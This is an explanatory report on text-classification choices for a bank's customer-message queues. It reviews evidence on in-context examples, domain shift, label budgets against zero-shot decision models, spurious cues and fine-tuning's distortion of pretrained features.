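In an early comparison on 16 datasets, *Language Models for Text Classification: Is In-Context Learning Enough?* (Edwards and Camacho-Collados, 2024) found only a small average benefit from giving models one random example per label. Performance was measured in micro F1, which gives more weight to common classes than macro F1 does. Averaged over three prompts, the score rose from 0.416 to 0.463 for Flan-T5 (780 million parameters) and from 0.309 to 0.336 for LLaMA 2 (7 billion).

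Whether the examples helped depended on the instruction. With a generic instruction ("Pick one category for the following text"), they lowered Flan-T5's score from 0.510 to 0.446 and LLaMA 2's from 0.332 to 0.305. With an instruction that mentioned the kind of text, they helped both models. Flan-T5's best average score came from the generic instruction without examples, so someone who tested the instructions first would have had no reason to add examples.

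Results also varied between datasets. Examples raised LLaMA 2's score from 0.498 to 0.849 on BBC news topics but lowered it from 0.331 to 0.005 on toxic comments, where several labels can apply at once. Examples also lowered Flan-T5's score by nearly five points, from 0.948, on IMDB film reviews, which had been part of its instruction tuning.

Newer models gain more from examples on average, but they still lose accuracy on some tasks. In Krishna Kumar's tests, one example lowered accuracy in 21 of the 64 pairings of model and dataset, sometimes by only a fraction of a point, and eight examples lowered it in 12. The gains tended to be largest where the model had done poorly without examples. On SST-2, one example raised Gemma-3-1B from 48.9%, about chance, to 77.7%, but lowered Gemma-3-4B from 94.1% to 87.2%.

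Examples can have the opposite effect on a model of similar size, even on the same dataset. In Song and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.2-1B scored 89.7% on SST-2 with no examples, 72.1% with one and 56.3% with two. On TREC's question types, one example raised its score from 40.0% to 78.4%. Size and average accuracy are therefore poor guides to how examples will affect a model's performance on a particular task.

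Imbalanced examples are a known cause of lost accuracy. If five of eight examples are labelled "billing", the model may choose that label too often. *How Robust are LLMs to In-Context Majority Label Bias?* (2023) notes that such imbalances are hard to avoid in industry, where companies often have limited data. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 also favoured labels near the end of the prompt, so placing an "account" example last can lead the model to assign that label to messages that belong elsewhere. Their correction with a content-free input also corrects for both biases, provided that the input follows the same examples. The bank can reduce both by using the same number of examples for each queue and averaging over several orders, though each extra order requires another pass through the model.

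In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) distinguish bias caused by the examples from a model's general bias towards certain label names. They add a third kind, in which the typical vocabulary of a domain favours one label. Words common in insurance messages could push a model towards one queue even if the examples were perfectly balanced.

Examples can also bias a model in a way that doesn't depend on their labels. On MRPC, a set of sentence pairs to mark as similar or different in meaning, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy fell from 67.6% with no examples to 33.6% with one, and to 33.5% with one wrongly labelled example. About two thirds of the pairs are similar, so a model would get these scores if it answered "similar" nearly every time without an example and "different" nearly every time with one. Accuracy alone can't prove that this happened, but the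 bank can check for it by counting how often the model chooses each queue before and after adding examples.

Long examples can push the instruction out of the prompt. On IMDB, Mistral-7B fell from 90.9% with four examples to 76.0% with eight. Krishna Kumar had limited prompts to 2,048 tokens and cut longer ones from the start, where the instruction was. By Edwards and Camacho-Collados' count, an IMDB review averages 231 tokens, so eight examples and the test review come to about 2,079 tokens even without the instruction. Many prompts must therefore have lost their instruction. But none of the other seven models lost more than two points when going from four examples to eight, so they could apparently infer the task from the examples that remained.

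With many classes, even one example per class can make a long prompt. The newsgroup posts in Edwards and Camacho-Collados' tests average 285 tokens, so one per label takes about 1,700 tokens with 6 labels and 5,700 with 20. Flan-T5 gained 12 points from examples with 6 labels and almost nothing with 20. LLaMA 2 gained 4 points with 6 labels and 19 with 20, perhaps because it had done so badly on the 20 without examples. Messages in banking77 are short, so one example for each of its 77 intents fits easily into a current model's prompt, but eight for each would mean 616 examples.

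### Choosing examples similar to the message

If the bank had thousands of labelled messages, it could put a different small set of them in the prompt for each new message. An embedding model can find the stored examples with the highest cosine similarity to the new message.

The search might match "I was charged twice for the same transfer" with "You took the payment two times", which is labelled "billing". Researchers call this method *k*NN, for *k* nearest neighbours. It works best when similar messages tend to share a label, because the examples then hint strongly at the answer. But the prompt changes with each message, so the program can't reuse stored results for the examples.

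Milios, Reddy and Bahdanau (2023), in *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels*, used this kind of search because examples for every label would not fit in the prompt. The prompt for each text showed only some of the labels. This keeps the prompt short, but the search can miss the right label. If the prompt has no separate list of labels, the model then has little chance of answering correctly.

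Similar texts can also have different labels. "Why was my payment declined?" and "Why was my password declined?" share most of their words but belong to different queues. Song and colleagues therefore added a second step. They took the 20 training examples most similar to the new text and asked a decision model whether each would help classify it. They then put the examples with the highest probability of "true" into another language model's prompt. Despite the paper's title, the decision models were two open models, JEV-9B and NeoJev-4B, not TypeSafe's Jev. The table gives average accuracy over TREC, AG News, MNLI (an entailment dataset) and two film-review datasets.

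| Model that classifies | No examples | 8 most similar | 8 chosen by JEV-9B | 8 chosen by NeoJev-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.9% | 64.1% | 67.5% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.1% | 73.8% | 78.3% | 80.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2% | 78.0% | 80.8% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.4% | 81.7% | 83.0% | 83.3% |

Most of the improvement over no examples came from the similarity search, although Song and colleagues did not compare against randomly chosen examples. The decision models added another 1 to 6 points. But on SST-2, Llama-3.2-1B scored about 90% with no examples, 65% with the eight most similar examples, and 61% with the eight chosen by the decision models.

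The extra gain may partly come from the decision model classifying the text itself. It reads the new message, the candidate example and the example's label. If it can tell that the message is about billing, it will probably rate examples labelled "billing" as more useful, and the smaller model then gets a prompt filled with examples that have the right label. The results on TREC fit this explanation. With four examples, NeoJev-4B's choices raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 72.4% to 92.0%, and Geuter and colleagues had already got 87.4% from another 4-billion-parameter model with no examples. Song and colleagues do not report how accurately their decision models classify the texts directly. That comparison matters because choosing the examples takes 20 decisions per message, while classifying the message takes one.

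To reduce computation, they trained a small network to imitate JEV-9B's ratings. With four examples in the prompt, it beat plain similarity by 3.0 points on Llama-3.2-1B, 3.7 on Qwen3-1.7B and 1.7 on Qwen3-8B. The gain on Llama-3.1-8B is unclear because the paper gives two scores for plain similarity, 78.5% and 74.8%. When they left the test dataset out of its training, the network still gained 1.6 and 2.0 points on the two smallest models.

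These experiments use more labelled data than the bank has. The full AG News training set contains over 100,000 articles, and anyone with that many labels could fine-tune a model instead. The bank's 24 messages all fit in one prompt, so the bank has little need to choose among them.

Apparently, no one has published a test of whether decision models become more accurate when the request contains labelled examples. Song and colleagues used decision models to choose examples for other models. Deußer and colleagues, who ran the largest test of Jev, gave it no examples. The bank could include its 24 messages in the request's text field, but it would have to measure the effect itself.

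### Examples from another domain

After the bank buys the insurer, the bank's 24 examples still show the right format and the right three labels, but the wrong kind of text. Their mapping from text to label is also wrong wherever the insurer labels things differently. Brown and colleagues expected examples in a prompt to be less likely than fine-tuning to teach a model accidental patterns, but the risk can still be large.

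The most direct evidence comes from Hatanpää, Smith and Kumar's *On Distributional Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Classification* (2025). They tested open models on several classification tasks, with examples from one domain or dialect and test texts from another. They also used adversarial test texts, which are designed to be difficult for a classifier. Accuracy was significantly lower than with examples that matched the test texts, and adding more examples made it worse.

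Krishna Kumar's results with flipped labels show a similar pattern. On SST-2, the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 78.5% with one flipped example, 66.4% with four and 37.4% with eight. Adding examples seems to strengthen the prompt's influence on the model, whether or not the examples suit the text being classified. If the bank added another hundred banking messages to the prompt, the model could therefore get worse at sorting insurance messages.

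Hatanpää and colleagues got better results when they replaced examples from the wrong domain with a description of the target texts in the instruction. Across six families of open models, these zero-shot prompts matched the accuracy of prompts with examples from the target domain. This doesn't show that a zero-shot prompt without a description would also do better than examples from the wrong domain. The bank could write a description in a minute, without any labels: "These messages come from motor insurance customers and are about premiums, claims and accidents."

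Other studies give less direct evidence. In an appendix, Wei and colleagues took examples from one review dataset and test texts from another, and small models' accuracy fell by up to 36%. But the labels were meaningless words such as "Foo" and "Bar", so the models depended on the examples far more than they would with meaningful names like "billing". The random sentences in Min and colleagues' test are also a poor stand-in for another domain, because their labels had no relation to the texts, while the bank's old messages have sensible labels.

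Examples of old labels may not help with new ones, even within one domain. *Large Language Models Meet Open-World Intent Discovery and Recognition* (2023) tested ChatGPT, which is not a small model, on ten banking intents, using examples from other banking intents. The examples did not help and even interfered with the task, whereas a fine-tuned model could use labelled data from the other intents. If the bank opened a separate queue for insurance claims, examples from the three old queues might do little to help a model recognise those claims.

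Examples from another domain can help when the task depends on reasoning that both domains share. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) found such gains on reasoning tasks, mostly once the prompt contained more than a certain number of examples. Above that number, adding examples helped more, which is the opposite of what Hatanpää and colleagues found. The examples seem to help by repairing the steps of an argument. Sorting a message into a queue rarely takes several steps, so the classification results are the better guide for the bank.

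Similarity search does not solve the problem by itself, because it returns the nearest examples even when none of them is close. *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (2026) treats the search as a problem of domain adaptation, in which the stored examples follow one distribution and the new texts another, and models the language model as a predictor that relies on the nearest examples. On that view, the search can fail in two ways. The nearest banking message may still be far from a description of a car accident, or it may be close but have a label that the insurer would not use. Leaving out examples below a minimum similarity would address the first failure but not the second, and could make the second worse by keeping the examples that look most relevant.

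The search is harder when nobody has any texts from the target domain yet, as on the day before the purchase. For this case, Xu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust In-Context Learning*, use other out-of-domain texts as a stand-in for the unknown target when they choose examples. They also require the chosen examples to differ from one another, so that the prompt doesn't rely on one narrow kind of message. This method made several language models more robust, but the bank would need a large and varied pool of labelled messages to choose from. It has only 24, so labelling a few insurance messages would probably help more than choosing better among the banking ones.

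## How many labelled examples it takes to beat zero-shot

Once the bank has a zero-shot classifier, labelling more messages is worthwhile only if a trained classifier becomes more accurate than the zero-shot one. The break-even point is the number of labelled examples at which this happens. Published figures range from about 30 to more than the 15,000 in a full training set, so it matters how researchers arrive at them.

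### Reading the break-even point off two curves

A learning curve plots a model's accuracy against the number of labelled examples it trained on. A zero-shot model uses none, so its curve is flat, and the break-even point is where the trained model's curve crosses it. Suppose the bank's zero-shot classifier gets 84% of messages right, and the bank trains another classifier several times at each of four training-set sizes.

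| Labels | Trained classifier | Lead over zero-shot | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71% | −13 points | −19 to −7 |
| 100 | 80% | −4 points | −9 to +1 |
| 200 | 86% | +2 points | −2 to +6 |
| 400 | 89% | +5 points | +2 to +8 |

A straight line between the second and third rows crosses 84% at about 167 labels. But the interval at 200 labels still includes zero, so the lead there could be due to chance. The first interval entirely above zero is at 400 labels, so a cautious estimate is between 200 and 400.

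Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, use this cautious rule. For each budget of *b* labels, they average the trained model's macro F1, *m*, over *K* training runs and subtract the zero-shot model's:

Δ(*b*) = (1/*K*) Σₖ *m*(trained model, run *k*, *b* labels) − *m*(zero-shot model)

They then redraw both the training runs and the test texts at random, with replacement, 10,000 times, and take the middle 95% of the resulting differences as the interval. The interval therefore includes chance variation from both training and the choice of test texts.

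Under this rule, a bigger test set can bring the break-even point forward by narrowing the interval, and a small one can hide it altogether. In *Train After You Measure*, Lucca (2026) trained two small decision models, Tev1-0.8B and Tev1-4B, on 50 to 587 of one person's emails and compared them with a logistic regression on word and character counts. With 50 labels, the regression identified the type of message 68.1% of the time, while the decision models scored 52.6% and 53.3% with no training on the emails. Always choosing the most common type would have scored 58.5%, so zero-shot was easy to beat. It is much less clear which trained model was better. Tev1-0.8B was 3.0 points behind the regression at 100 labels, 4.5 ahead at 300 and 0.7 ahead at 587. The test set had only 135 emails, so the interval around the regression's own accuracy was about 15 points wide. At that level of accuracy,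 a margin of 3 points either way would take about 840 test emails. A bank that wants to locate its break-even point precisely may have to label more messages for testing than for training.

The number of examples needed can also depend on the measure. With all 587 labels, Tev1-4B led the regression by 3.3 points in accuracy and by 17.5 in macro F1. The regression never predicted the two rarest types, which had seven and eight examples available for training. But only three test emails belonged to those types, so the larger lead is uncertain too.

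The idea of measuring a method in labelled examples goes back to Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, who compared two ways of training RoBERTa-large, filling a blank and adding a new head. They read the curves sideways, asking how many more labels one method needs to reach the same accuracy as the other. If filling a blank reaches 80% with 100 labels and a new head needs 400, the advantage at 80% is 300 labels. They averaged this over the range of accuracies, from *a₁* to *a₂*, that both methods reach:

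average advantage = 1/(*a₂* − *a₁*) × ∫ [*n*(head, *a*) − *n*(blank, *a*)] d*a*

For the same accuracy, filling a blank saved about 3,500 labels on the entailment dataset MNLI and 750 on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it needed about 420 more labels. These figures use the best of four runs at each training-set size, which favours methods whose results vary a lot.

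### Against the general models of 2023 and 2024

Many comparisons cover only models given few or no labelled examples and models trained on a full dataset. Edwards and Camacho-Collados, for example, found that models with no examples or one per label did considerably worse than smaller models fine-tuned on the whole training set, but did not establish how much of that set the smaller models needed to do better.

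Pecher and colleagues fine-tuned two small encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, on subsets that grew from one label per class to the full training set. They compared them with six general models, including Flan-T5, Mistral-7B, Llama-3 8B and GPT-4o mini, used with and without examples in the prompt. For a stricter break-even point that allows for variance, they subtract one standard deviation from the encoder's average score and add one to the general model's. For example, an encoder that averages 88 with a standard deviation of 3 has a higher average than a general model at 84 with a standard deviation of 2, but it fails the stricter test because 85 is below 86. The table gives the number of labels at which the best encoder overtook the best general model.

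| Dataset | Classes | Zero-shot rival: average | Zero-shot rival: with variance | In-context rival: average | In-context rival: with variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 2 | 350 | 900 | 9,000 | 20,000 |
| MRPC (same meaning?) | 2 | 350 | 500 | 375 | 700 |
| CoLA (grammatical?) | 2 | 350 | 700 | 500 | not reached |
| BoolQ (questions on a passage) | 2 | 4,250 | 6,000 | 5,000 | not reached |
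| AG News (topics) | 4 | 40 | 60 | 300 | 800 |
| TREC (question types) | 6 | 30 | 50 | 250 | 600 |
| SNIPS (intents) | 7 | 30 | 40 | 50 | not reached |
| DBPedia (topics) | 14 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 100 |

Pecher and colleagues report that 100 labels are needed on average, and that accounting for variance raises this by 100 to 200%. The average is not much help in planning a labelling budget, because the number differs so much between datasets. Against zero-shot prompting, the median is 195 and the mean is 680, and BoolQ needs over a hundred times as many labels as TREC. Variance adds less in this comparison, between 0 and 157%, because the same zero-shot prompt gives much the same score each time. Scores vary far more when the prompt includes examples. On SNIPS, the encoder beat such prompts on average with 50 labels, but when variance was taken into account it did not beat them even with all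 15,000.

The bank's 24 messages fall short of every figure in the table.

Bucher and Martini (2024), in *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models*, found that the number of labels needed was of a similar order of magnitude on four sets of political texts. On all four, RoBERTa-large overtook BART, a zero-shot entailment classifier of about the same size, once it had more than 200 labels, and its gains levelled off after 200 to 500. With the full training set, RoBERTa-large scored a macro F1 of 0.90 on the tone of economic news, compared with 0.84 for GPT-4, one of the much larger models tested.

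The gaps on their other tasks were much larger, but the set-up probably explains part of them. In classifying whether tweets supported Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court, RoBERTa-large scored 0.92 and the best zero-shot model 0.57, but the zero-shot prompt asked for a "positive" or "negative" stance without mentioning Kavanaugh. In detecting anger in German political texts, GPT-3.5 got 15% right with two labels to choose from, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. Reversing every answer would have given 85%, close to RoBERTa-large's 88%, so a mix-up of the two labels seems likelier than a model that cannot recognise anger. A poor zero-shot set-up makes the break-even point look lower than it is.

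### Against a decision model with identical options

Iqbal and colleagues were more careful about this. They wrote a name and a one-sentence description for every label before running any model, and limited every system to the same options for each text. On three of their five datasets, the options were all the labels. For HWU64 (requests to a home assistant, 64 intents) and CLINC150 (150 intents), they divided the labels into fixed groups of 18 to 22 and offered the group that contained the right answer. They had considered offering the right label with its nearest neighbours, but a classifier given only that list of options, without the text, could pick the right label 97.6% of the time on CLINC150.

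Fixed groups prevent that leak, but with them no model had to find the right group. When a simple classifier chose the group instead, it chose the wrong one for 6 to 7% of texts, and every system lost 5 to 6 points of accuracy.

Jev, the zero-shot model, was compared with three models trained on labelled examples: a word-count classifier, DeBERTa-v3-large, and Qwen3.5-4B with an adapter trained by QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a model whose frozen weights are compressed to 4 bits. The first two were trained on 100, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 labels, on 5,000 where the dataset was large enough, and on the full training set. The adapter was trained only on 100, 500 and 2,500. Each entry in the last three columns gives the range of label counts within which the trained model overtook Jev.

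| Dataset | Classes | Jev's macro F1 | DeBERTa | Word counts | Qwen3.5-4B adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 3 | 0.514 | 100–250 | 500–1,000 | 100 or fewer |
| Financial PhraseBank | 3 | 0.752 | 250–500 | not reached | 100 or fewer |
| TREC | 6 | 0.922 | 1,000–2,500 | not reached | 500–2,500 |
| HWU64 | 64 | 0.908 | 2,500–5,000 | not reached | 500–2,500 |
| CLINC150 | 150 | 0.978 | not reached | not reached | 500–2,500 |

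Training beat zero-shot most easily on hate speech. Jev had the best zero-shot score, 0.514. With the full training set, DeBERTa reached 0.703, and the word-count classifier, which mostly ignores word order, reached 0.645, at least 13 points above every zero-shot model.

On CLINC150, DeBERTa trained on all 14,939 texts led Jev by 0.4 points, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.8, so it does not count as having overtaken Jev. The adapter trained on 2,500 labels led by the same 0.4 points, but its interval ran from 0.03 to 0.8, so it does count. For most purposes all three are equally good at this task, and the adapter used a sixth of DeBERTa's labels.

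The adapter's narrow lead also depended on labels outside the budget. Iqbal and colleagues chose the best version of each trained model on a separate development set, which for CLINC150 held 2,994 labelled texts, more than the 2,500 in the budget. Perez and colleagues objected to leaving such labels out of the count. In a second experiment, Iqbal and colleagues used a fifth of each budget to choose the version and the rest to train the model. The adapter then trailed Jev by 0.2 points on CLINC150, with an interval from −0.7 to 0.3. DeBERTa's break-even ranges did not change on any dataset, although with 100 labels its score on Financial PhraseBank fell from 64.3 to 51.0.

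The second experiment also corrected DeBERTa's training schedule. In the first experiment, DeBERTa trained for fewer steps with 1,000 labels than with 500, and its scores on both intent datasets were lower at 1,000. With the new schedule, its macro F1 on CLINC150 at 1,000 labels rose from 51.5 to 77.4, still 20 points below Jev.

Jev beat every other zero-shot system in the main comparison on all five datasets, and it may not be a small model. A bank using a small zero-shot model should therefore expect to need fewer labels to match it. With 500 labels, the adapter beat the untrained Qwen3.5-4B on every dataset, by 3.1 to 21.9 points. The largest gain, on Financial PhraseBank, is inflated because the untrained model scored 9.6 points higher there with a more ordinary prompt.

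### Counting labels per class

One hundred labelled examples are plenty for three queues but far too few for 150 intents. When Iqbal and colleagues drew 100 examples from CLINC150, 50 classes had none.

| Total labels | Average per class, 3 classes | Examples per class, HWU64 | Examples per class, CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 | 1–2 | 0–1 |
| 500 | 167 | 2–9 | 3–4 |
| 2,500 | 833 | 9–44 | 14–17 |
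| 5,000 | 1,667 | 18–89 | 29–34 |

With 100 labelled examples, DeBERTa was 76 points behind Jev on CLINC150, and the adapter was 2.6 points behind. DeBERTa's new head has to learn every class from its examples, and a third of the classes had none. The adapter starts from a model that can already use the names and descriptions of the options, so it can still predict a class that has no examples.

DeBERTa's break-even point rises with the number of classes when counted in total labels, but the pattern mostly disappears when counted in labels per class. Dividing the totals evenly gives 33 to 83 labels per class on hate speech, 167 to 417 on TREC and 39 to 78 on HWU64. On CLINC150, about 100 labels per class were not enough to break even.

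*Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) compares Jev with about 20 classifiers built on small embedding models, including SetFit. The best of these matched Jev with at most 20 labels per class on all 77 intents in banking77 (at most 1,540 labels in total), about 95 per class on a set of tweets and about 500 per class on the CFPB dataset. These figures favour the trained classifiers because the researchers picked the best one for each case on the same texts they used for scoring.

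### What moves the break-even point

Pecher and colleagues found that tasks with two classes needed far more labels than tasks with several. In Iqbal and colleagues' results, the tasks with the most classes needed the most labels. These findings are compatible because the break-even point depends on both zero-shot performance and how quickly the trained model improves with more labels, and the number of classes is only one influence on each.

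TREC shows how much the break-even point depends on the accuracy of the zero-shot model. An encoder needed 30 labelled questions to beat the general models in Pecher and colleagues' study, while a larger encoder needed between 1,000 and 2,500 to beat Jev. The experiments differ in their details, but the number rose because zero-shot models got much better at TREC, perhaps partly through leaked test questions. Break-even points measured in 2024 are therefore probably too low for anyone choosing between a current zero-shot model and an encoder.

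More classes slow down training. The clearest evidence comes from a related task, finding personal information in text, because the number of classes changed while the texts stayed the same. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) trained an encoder either to mark any personal information or to distinguish 17 kinds. When the training set was small, the encoder did worse with 17 kinds, and with about six examples of each, it could not learn to tell them apart.

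More classes may also hurt a zero-shot model, depending on how easy their names are to interpret. CLINC150's intents are everyday requests, and Jev scored 0.978 when offered the right group. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* replaced the classifiers from published papers with Jev. Some of its tasks had hundreds of labels that were harder to interpret, such as 737 techniques for attacking computer systems. Jev reached a median of 87% of the published method's score on tasks with at most ten possible answers, and 61% on tasks with a hundred or more.

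A category's name can also be clear but misstate what belongs in it. In Bucher and Martini's data on political parties and the European Union, the middle category covered criticism of EU policies and demands for reform, but the zero-shot prompt called it "Pro-Leave demands". A party that wants to reform the EU does not necessarily want to leave it, so a model that took the name literally would make mistakes that a few dozen examples could correct.

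Annotators sometimes follow labelling rules that are not written down. In one hate-speech dataset in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, annotators also used the class "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. They applied it to 150 posts, while Jev, following the literal meaning of the name, applied it to 85. The researchers attributed 18 of the 34 test sets on which Jev fell short of the published method to an unstated convention of this kind, though a language model drafted these explanations and one of the researchers checked them. Jev matched the published method on all 8 test sets where that method had not trained on the dataset's own labels, but on only 4 of the 38 where it had.

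Conventions are probably not the whole explanation. When the researchers added sentences stating the conventions to Jev's questions, its score rose by 2.5 points. Searching for better questions with 500 labels and a validation set raised it by 14.4. Stating a convention may also fail if the model gives more weight to the label's name than to its definition, as Azizi and colleagues found with Laya. Still, if the bank files failed payments under "technical", it should put that in the queue's definition and test the zero-shot model again before paying anyone to label 500 messages. The researchers could not tell from a task's description whether its label names would be enough, so the bank will have to measure this too.

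In each of these studies, the training and test texts came from the same collection, so every added label was an example of the kind of text the model would be tested on. After the purchase, the bank can't count on this. If its trained model matches zero-shot on banking messages at 250 labels, the bank can't use that figure to estimate how many banking messages it would need to beat zero-shot on descriptions of car accidents. The trained model's accuracy on those descriptions could level off below zero-shot accuracy, however many banking messages the bank adds.

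## Why accuracy falls on inputs unlike the examples

A classifier trained on the bank's messages can do well on new messages from the bank but badly on an insurer's. It may have learned a cue that works only at the bank, or training may have changed the encoder in a way that suits only banking texts. The insurer may also use the same queue name for different kinds of messages.

### Cues that work in one domain only

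A cue is anything in a text that helps predict its label. Suppose the bank only has to separate technical messages from billing ones, and a classifier could use either of two cues. The first is whether the message mentions the app. Banking customers rarely mention the app unless it has failed, so this cue gives the right label for 95% of their messages. Insurance customers pay premiums through an app and complain about a claims website, so the same cue gives the right label for only 40% of theirs. The second cue, whether the customer describes a fault, gives the right label for 80% of messages in both domains.

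| Cue | Right on banking | Right on insurance | Chance of no mistake on 16 banking examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the app | 95% | 40% | 0.95¹⁶ = 0.44 |
| Describes a fault | 80% | 80% | 0.80¹⁶ = 0.03 |

If the cues make their mistakes independently, the app cue makes fewer mistakes than the fault cue in about 86% of such samples, and more in only 5%. Training that minimises mistakes on the examples will therefore usually produce a classifier that relies on the app cue. That classifier gets 40% of insurance messages right, which is worse than tossing a coin. Adding banking examples doesn't help, because with 100 of them the app cue is almost certain to make fewer mistakes than the fault cue.

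Using both cues doesn't help either. If the two queues are equally common, the best way to combine independent cues is to weight each by the logarithm of its odds of being right. The weights are log(0.95/0.05) = 2.9 for the app cue and log(0.80/0.20) = 1.4 for the fault cue. The app cue outweighs the fault cue whenever they conflict, so the combined classifier gives the same answers as the app cue alone. This problem doesn't show up in a test on banking messages, because the app cue is better on those messages.

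Utama, Moosavi and colleagues showed a model learning a cue of this kind in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (2021). They trained RoBERTa-large to compare two sentences by filling in a blank with a label word. In ordinary datasets, sentences that share most of their words usually match in meaning, so word overlap is a good cue. It fails on pairs such as "the cat chased the mouse" and "the mouse chased the cat", which are common in the test sets HANS (entailment) and PAWS (duplicate questions).

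| Test set | Measure | No examples | 512 examples per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary entailment pairs | Accuracy | 51.1 | 84.3 |
| HANS | Accuracy | 62.6 | 54.8 |
| QQP, ordinary question pairs | F1 | 35.4 | 82.1 |
| PAWS | F1 | 51.8 | 29.6 |

Training greatly improved scores on ordinary sentence pairs but lowered them on difficult ones. Median accuracy fell below 10% on one part of HANS where the second sentence reuses words from the first but doesn't follow from it. Changing the number of passes through the examples made little difference, so Utama and colleagues attribute the drop to the number of examples, few of which contradict the cue that shared words mean the second sentence follows.

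Researchers built HANS and PAWS so that relying on word overlap would lead to wrong answers, so an ordinary change of domain would probably reduce accuracy less. The problem may also be smaller for stronger models. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) tests models trained on standard full-size datasets. It measures their reliance on word overlap as the gap in performance between pairs where overlap suggests the right label and pairs where it suggests the wrong one.

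### A limit on the error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on a classifier's error in the target domain. For a classifier *h* that chooses between two labels,

*ε*(target, *h*) ≤ *ε*(source, *h*) + ½ *d*(source, target) + *λ*

The first term on the right is the classifier's error rate in the source domain. For the second, take any two classifiers of the kind the developer is training and measure how often they disagree in each domain. Half the divergence *d* is the largest difference between those two rates, over all possible pairs. The last term, *λ*, belongs to the best single classifier for both domains, and is its source error plus its target error. (The full theorem has a further term for estimating *d* from a limited number of texts.)

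The proof compares *h* with the best joint classifier, *h\**. On an insurance message, *h* can be wrong only if *h\** is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on insurance messages is at most their rate on banking messages plus half the divergence. On banking messages, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding up these rates gives the bound.

The two cues provide numbers for each term. Suppose they are the only classifiers available, and training has chosen the app cue, whose source error is 0.05. The cues disagree whenever exactly one of them is right:

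- on banking messages, 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.23
- on insurance messages, 0.40 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.56

Half the divergence is therefore 0.33. The best joint classifier is the fault cue, so *λ* is 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40. The bound is 0.05 + 0.33 + 0.40 = 0.78, and the true error is 0.60. The theorem holds, but knowing that the classifier will get at most 78% of messages wrong is no use to the bank.

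Bounds computed on real data are often just as loose. Ben-David and colleagues trained linear classifiers on Amazon reviews, with clothing as the target domain. For books and DVDs, their estimate of the distance alone was well above 0.5, the error rate of random guessing. They could ignore *λ* because a classifier that weighs positive words against negative ones should work for any product. But estimating *λ* generally requires labelled target texts, and anyone with enough of those could train on them directly.

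Much of the bound's looseness comes from taking the worst case over every pair of classifiers. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that one of the pair is already known, because it is the classifier the developer trained. Searching only for the other gives a tighter bound. The worst case is also unrealistic. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) observes that the true labels don't depend on which classifier someone has trained. For example, the bound has to allow for an insurer choosing its queues to contradict the bank's classifier as often as possible, which insurers don't do.

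The theory is more useful as a guide to which factors matter. Ben-David and colleagues extended it to training on a mixture of source and target examples, and found that once there are enough labelled target examples, adding source examples only does harm, even if the supply is unlimited. For a linear classifier on 1,600 words and word pairs, with a distance between domains close to those in their review data, the formula gives a threshold of about 3,130 labelled target texts. Their experiments showed the same general pattern, though the figure of 3,130 comes from the loose bound.

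### How fine-tuning can distort the encoder

Fine-tuning teaches the model cues from the examples, but it can also damage what the encoder had already learned. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) call this feature distortion in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. The features are the numbers in the encoder's output vector.

A tiny model shows how this happens. Suppose the encoder reduces each message to one number by adding the count of fault words typical of banking to the count of those typical of insurance, each with a weight of 1. Suppose also that this sum is exactly the right score for "technical". The head multiplies the sum by a weight *v*, so the ideal *v* is 1. None of the banking examples contains an insurance fault word.

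A linear probe learns *v* = 1 and is right in both domains. Full fine-tuning changes the head and the encoder together. If *v* starts at 0 and training takes very small steps, *v* ends at 0.79 and the encoder's weight for banking words ends at 1.27. Their product is 1, so the model fits every banking example perfectly. The encoder's weight for insurance words stays at 1 because its input is zero in every banking example, so insurance fault words count for 0.79 instead of the correct 1. If *v* had started at 2, they would count for 1.82.

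Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this for two-layer linear networks with good pretrained features, then tested the idea on real networks. The table gives average accuracy over six source datasets and ten target datasets.

| Training | Source domain | Target domain |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then whole network | 85.7% | 68.9% |

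Training the head first works because the head is already nearly right when the encoder starts to change, so the encoder needs to change less. Early stopping was not enough to fix full fine-tuning. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the target data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for training the head alone.

All ten tests used images, and each training set had at least 20,000 of them, so the seven-point gap is a poor estimate of how much accuracy the bank would lose. The result also depends on good pretrained features and a large shift between source and target data. On one target set collected almost exactly like its source, full fine-tuning beat training only the head by 92.3% to 82.7%. RoBERTa's raw features may not be good enough, since a linear probe on them did poorly in Uddin and colleagues' tests.

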